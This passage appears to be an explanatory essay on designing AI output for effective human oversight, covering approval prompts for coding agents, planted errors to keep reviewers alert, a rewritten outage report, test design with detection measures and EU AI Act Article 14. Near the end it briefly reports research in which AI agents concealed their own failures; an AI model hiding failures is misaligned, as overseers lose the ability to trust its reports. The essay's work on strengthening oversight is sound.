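An AI can make an error in an assumption, such as the estimated ticket price in the aquarium task, so its output should list the assumptions that matter. The output should also separate what the AI looked for and didn't find from what it never checked. "No errors before 14:02" is evidence about the cause of an outage only if the AI searched the earlier logs.

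Listing assumptions takes only a line or two. It doesn't help if the AI lists harmless assumptions and omits the wrong one, which it may have no record of making.

Asking readers to find the assumptions themselves has weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

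People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty outputs than people who answered the what-if question, but did not do significantly better than people who just clicked. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower for the assumptions group than for those who just clicked. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but these conflicting results are a poor reason to add another step for every reviewer.

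### Keep detail one step away

A summary can link each claim to the graph, log or quotation that supports it. This keeps the complete record available for the review stage without making a responder read it during the outage.

There is little evidence for such layered displays. The closest test is in *To Trust or to Think*, where one group had to click to see the AI's suggestion. That group did about as well as the other groups with delayed help, but the button hid the AI's whole answer rather than just the detail beneath a summary. In Microsoft's study of AI agents, links from a list of requirements to screenshots may have saved time, but people caught no more errors with them.

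Many readers of layered output never open the detail, as in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, so anything that could change the decision has to be visible from the start. Layering also fails when a wrong number in the summary looks ordinary, because the reader has no reason to check it against the log.

### Merge repeats and rank by severity

If ten servers report the same fault, the engineer needs one message with a count of the servers affected. The medical studies of repeated reminders and severity tiers support this rule only indirectly. A severity label helps only if the top level is rare, and at Milford Haven it was not rare.

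Merging error messages can hide a second problem. For example, nine of ten merged messages might come from servers that can't reach the database, and the tenth from a server with a full disk that produces the same error. The system should split the group when a message differs in location, timing or severity. Somebody also has to maintain the ranking of warnings, and a serious warning with a low rank may get less attention than it would in an unranked list.

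### Ask for approval where a person can add something

Users approve nearly all of a coding agent's permission prompts, and paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might protect users better if the remaining ones concern decisions that need human judgement.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to do this in a position paper, which doesn't test them. Developers can define what an agent may do without approval and have software check anything that doesn't need judgement. The agent can finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, so a person sees related changes together. It should still stop before consequential actions and, where possible, offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject.

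The value of a prompt depends on the type of action, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds to answer and a dangerous action would take ten hours to repair. If one routine action in 10,000 is dangerous and users catch 14% of those, each prompt saves half a second of repair work on average. If one consequential action in 100 is dangerous and users catch half, each prompt saves three minutes. Removing routine prompts also makes dangerous actions a larger share of the prompts that remain, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

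Overseers may prefer this division of work too. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, people who checked AI-graded tests felt better about judging borderline cases and looking for errors the AI was likely to make than about checking every answer. They also wanted clear responsibilities and a way to contribute that felt meaningful.

However, automated checks miss some dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did. Approving a plan also may not prevent harm if the agent departs from it, or if several harmless-looking steps combine to do damage. The agent should therefore ask for approval again when the plan changes, and a person should approve any irreversible action beforehand, not just review it afterward.

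### Plant errors to keep reviewers alert

Even with fewer prompts, overseers still have to look for rare faults. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how airports respond to the same problem with threat image projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images. Screeners are told whether they noticed each fake, and at many airports those who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in this study caught 88% of the fakes.

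Becker and colleagues tracked students' eye movements to find out how planted targets help. The students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets when planted ones were mixed in and 68.0% without them, and false alarms didn't rise significantly. They looked sooner at items that resembled the targets planted most often, but didn't inspect more items in each picture. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. A further experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. Since planting one kind of target doesn't help people find another, a team should plant the kinds of error it most needs people to catch.

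Reviewers need time to check the planted items. In the first experiment, planted items and a similar method that grouped the extra pictures in the middle of the task also made people about 8% slower to clear a picture with no target. Mitchell and colleagues add that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the scores to judge performance, and reviewers might then try to raise their scores instead of reviewing better.

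Planted errors also fail if overseers can tell they were planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for images with a bag or suitcase. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes could score well and still miss real weapons.

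Changing one timestamp in a real AI report would probably be more convincing than inventing a whole diagnosis. The software must reveal the change as soon as the engineer responds, before anyone acts on the altered report.

### The 1,200-word incident report, rewritten

The engineer whose database has run out of connections could receive this message instead of the long report. The engineer can open anything marked with an arrow.

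> **Decide now:** undo the 14:02 configuration change, or look elsewhere?
>
> **Impact:** 40% of requests have failed since 14:05.
>
> **Evidence:** The database has no free connections. It had 190 free before the change. ▸ Connection graph
>
> **Looked for, not found:** errors before 14:02. ▸ Error log
>
> **Not checked:** database maintenance records (no access). If anyone worked on the database today, ask them before undoing anything.
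>
> **AI diagnosis:** The change caused the outage (85% confidence). Undoing it takes 3 minutes and is reversible.
>
> ▸ Five other causes ▸ Timeline ▸ Full reasoning

The message has about 85 words and takes 20 seconds to read, compared with 4 minutes 40 seconds for the report. It is almost as short as the original 80-word version, but it also covers what the AI didn't find or check.

The first line offers two choices, and the AI's diagnosis comes only after the evidence. The engineer doesn't have to record a judgement first, because undoing the change is quick and reversible. If undoing it could delete customers' orders, the first line should state that risk, and a pause before acting would be worth the delay.

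The connection graph should come straight from the monitoring system. A graph based on the AI's description could mislead people, as the green ticks did in Microsoft's study. The engineer can use the error log to try to disprove the diagnosis, because errors before 14:02 would mean the change couldn't have started the outage.

The caveat about maintenance must stay because it could change what the engineer does next, the AI can't resolve it, and the engineer can settle it by asking a colleague one question. A sentence such as "other factors may have contributed" is true of almost every outage and wouldn't change what the engineer does.

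Reading time alone is a weak reason to remove caveats. The maintenance caveat takes about 4.4 seconds to read. If a wrong diagnosis wastes 15 minutes, the caveat is worth including when it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing one. A 150-word account of another possible cause takes 35 seconds to read and would need about a 4% chance, which some alternatives would have. A better reason to move minor caveats out of the way is that they can weaken the important ones, as they did in the drug adverts.

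The five other causes are behind a link because the engineer needs them mainly if the answer is "look elsewhere". One of them should move into the main message if it would make undoing the change harmful. The confidence figure should stay only if the team has compared the AI's past confidence with how often it was right. Otherwise, the engineer could trust the "85%" without knowing whether it is reliable.

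After the outage, the people who review it should get the full report.

### A test that a team could run

A team can find out whether the short message works better by testing it on past incidents with known causes.

1. For each incident, prepare a correct diagnosis and a wrong one. Make the wrong one by changing a timestamp, for example, or removing a log entry that would contradict it.
2. Write each diagnosis in three forms: a short message with expandable evidence, a 1,200-word report with the same facts, and a 1,200-word report that adds alternatives, reasoning and logs.
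3. Show each engineer a random mix in a simulated system. Half of the diagnoses should be wrong, and nobody should see the same incident twice.
4. Record the decision time, whether the engineer accepts the diagnosis, what they do next, their confidence from 1 to 6 and which links they open.
5. Let the engineers use one form in their daily work for several weeks, with occasional planted errors, and then repeat the test with new incidents.

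Comparing the short message with the long report that has the same facts isolates the effect of length, and comparing the two long reports isolates the effect of the extra content. Writing a right and a wrong version of every incident avoids the problem in the study of short, medium and long answers, which used different questions for each length.

The team should calculate d′ and c for each form, but d′ can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to inspect bags as usual and then to be readier to call a bag suspicious. This instruction should have changed only their criterion, but their d′ fell too. One likely reason is that some weapons are much easier to see than others, so suspicion varies more among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. The ordinary formula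 assumes equal variation. An alternative measure allows for the difference:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of suspicion among sound items divided by the spread among faulty ones. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 screeners, and recommend reporting both d′ and dₐ calculated with that value.

This choice can change the conclusion. In the invented results used earlier to explain d′, a reviewer rejected 60% of faulty outputs and 11% of sound ones with short reports, and 89% and 40% with long reports. The d′ was 1.48 both times, which suggested that the long reports only made the reviewer more suspicious. But with s at 0.5, dₐ is 1.10 for short reports and 1.71 for long ones. If faults in AI reports vary as much as weapons in luggage, the long reports would have helped the reviewer tell faulty outputs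 from sound ones. A team that collects confidence ratings can estimate s from its own data.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in d′ between two forms, the test needs about 275 wrong and 275 sound diagnoses per form, assuming reviewers roughly like the one with short reports. Twenty engineers would each have to judge 84 diagnoses. Detecting a difference of 1.0 takes a quarter as many. Judgements by the same person aren't fully independent, so the real numbers are probably higher.

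Because of the low-prevalence effect, a test in which half the diagnoses are wrong will also make engineers look better at catching errors than they are in daily work. Errors should therefore be rare during the practice period. That period should run for weeks because early results may not last, as with the evidence-only display in the DeepMind study.

Before the test, the team should agree on how many minutes of delay are as bad as one wrong action. Otherwise, it may find that one form is faster and another more accurate, and have no way to choose between them.

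### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Engineers' preferences may be a poor guide to which form works best, although asking for them would be much easier than testing performance. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants rated the what-if question as more helpful than the assumptions question, although the group that answered the what-if question accepted the most faulty outputs.

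People who don't notice an error can't take it into account in their ratings. An engineer who has just accepted a wrong diagnosis will rate it as convincing. Ratings collected after the engineer learns the true cause would be fairer, but still an indirect measure of something the team can count.

Ratings help predict whether people will keep using a tool. They can also reveal confusing labels or missing links, but they can't replace a count of wrong actions.

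### Objections to short output

The experiments on brief answers and length penalties showed that short output can hide uncertainty. A required "Not checked" line helps, but only with gaps that the AI can identify. A long report might contain the decisive clue even if the AI didn't identify it as important. The team should therefore compare a sample of short messages with the full records and count how often a message left out something that would have changed the decision. If this happens often, the messages are too short.

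Whoever selects the content also steers the reader. A company that sells an AI agent may prefer summaries that make it look reliable, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their own failures. Longer reports give a determined reader more information, but the writer still steers the reader through order and emphasis. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw logs of its actions. They also recommend that overseers not benefit when an output is approved, and the same principle could apply to whoever designs the template. Somebody still has to decide what goes in the first 85 words, but these measures make steering easier to detect.

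People also dislike extra steps, though in *To Trust or to Think* the dislike was mild. On a five-point scale, participants rated the system's complexity at 2.95 when they had to wait for the AI's help and 2.64 when they saw it at once. They rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the extra steps, so such steps may help least with reviewers who already tend to accept what they see.

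Even mild dislike matters if people can avoid the step, as coding-agent users do when they switch off permission prompts. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act. They are replying to the argument that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. The difference is a good reason to keep some friction, but it doesn't show that people will tolerate much of it. A forced pause is probably practical before an agent deletes a database, but not before it lists the files in a folder.

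### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

The Act's current rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

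These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as certain ones used in employment and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no limit on the length of an output and no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. An AI system that diagnoses outages on an ordinary company's website would probably not count as high-risk, so the engineer's employer would have to decide for itself whether the reports are fit to act on.
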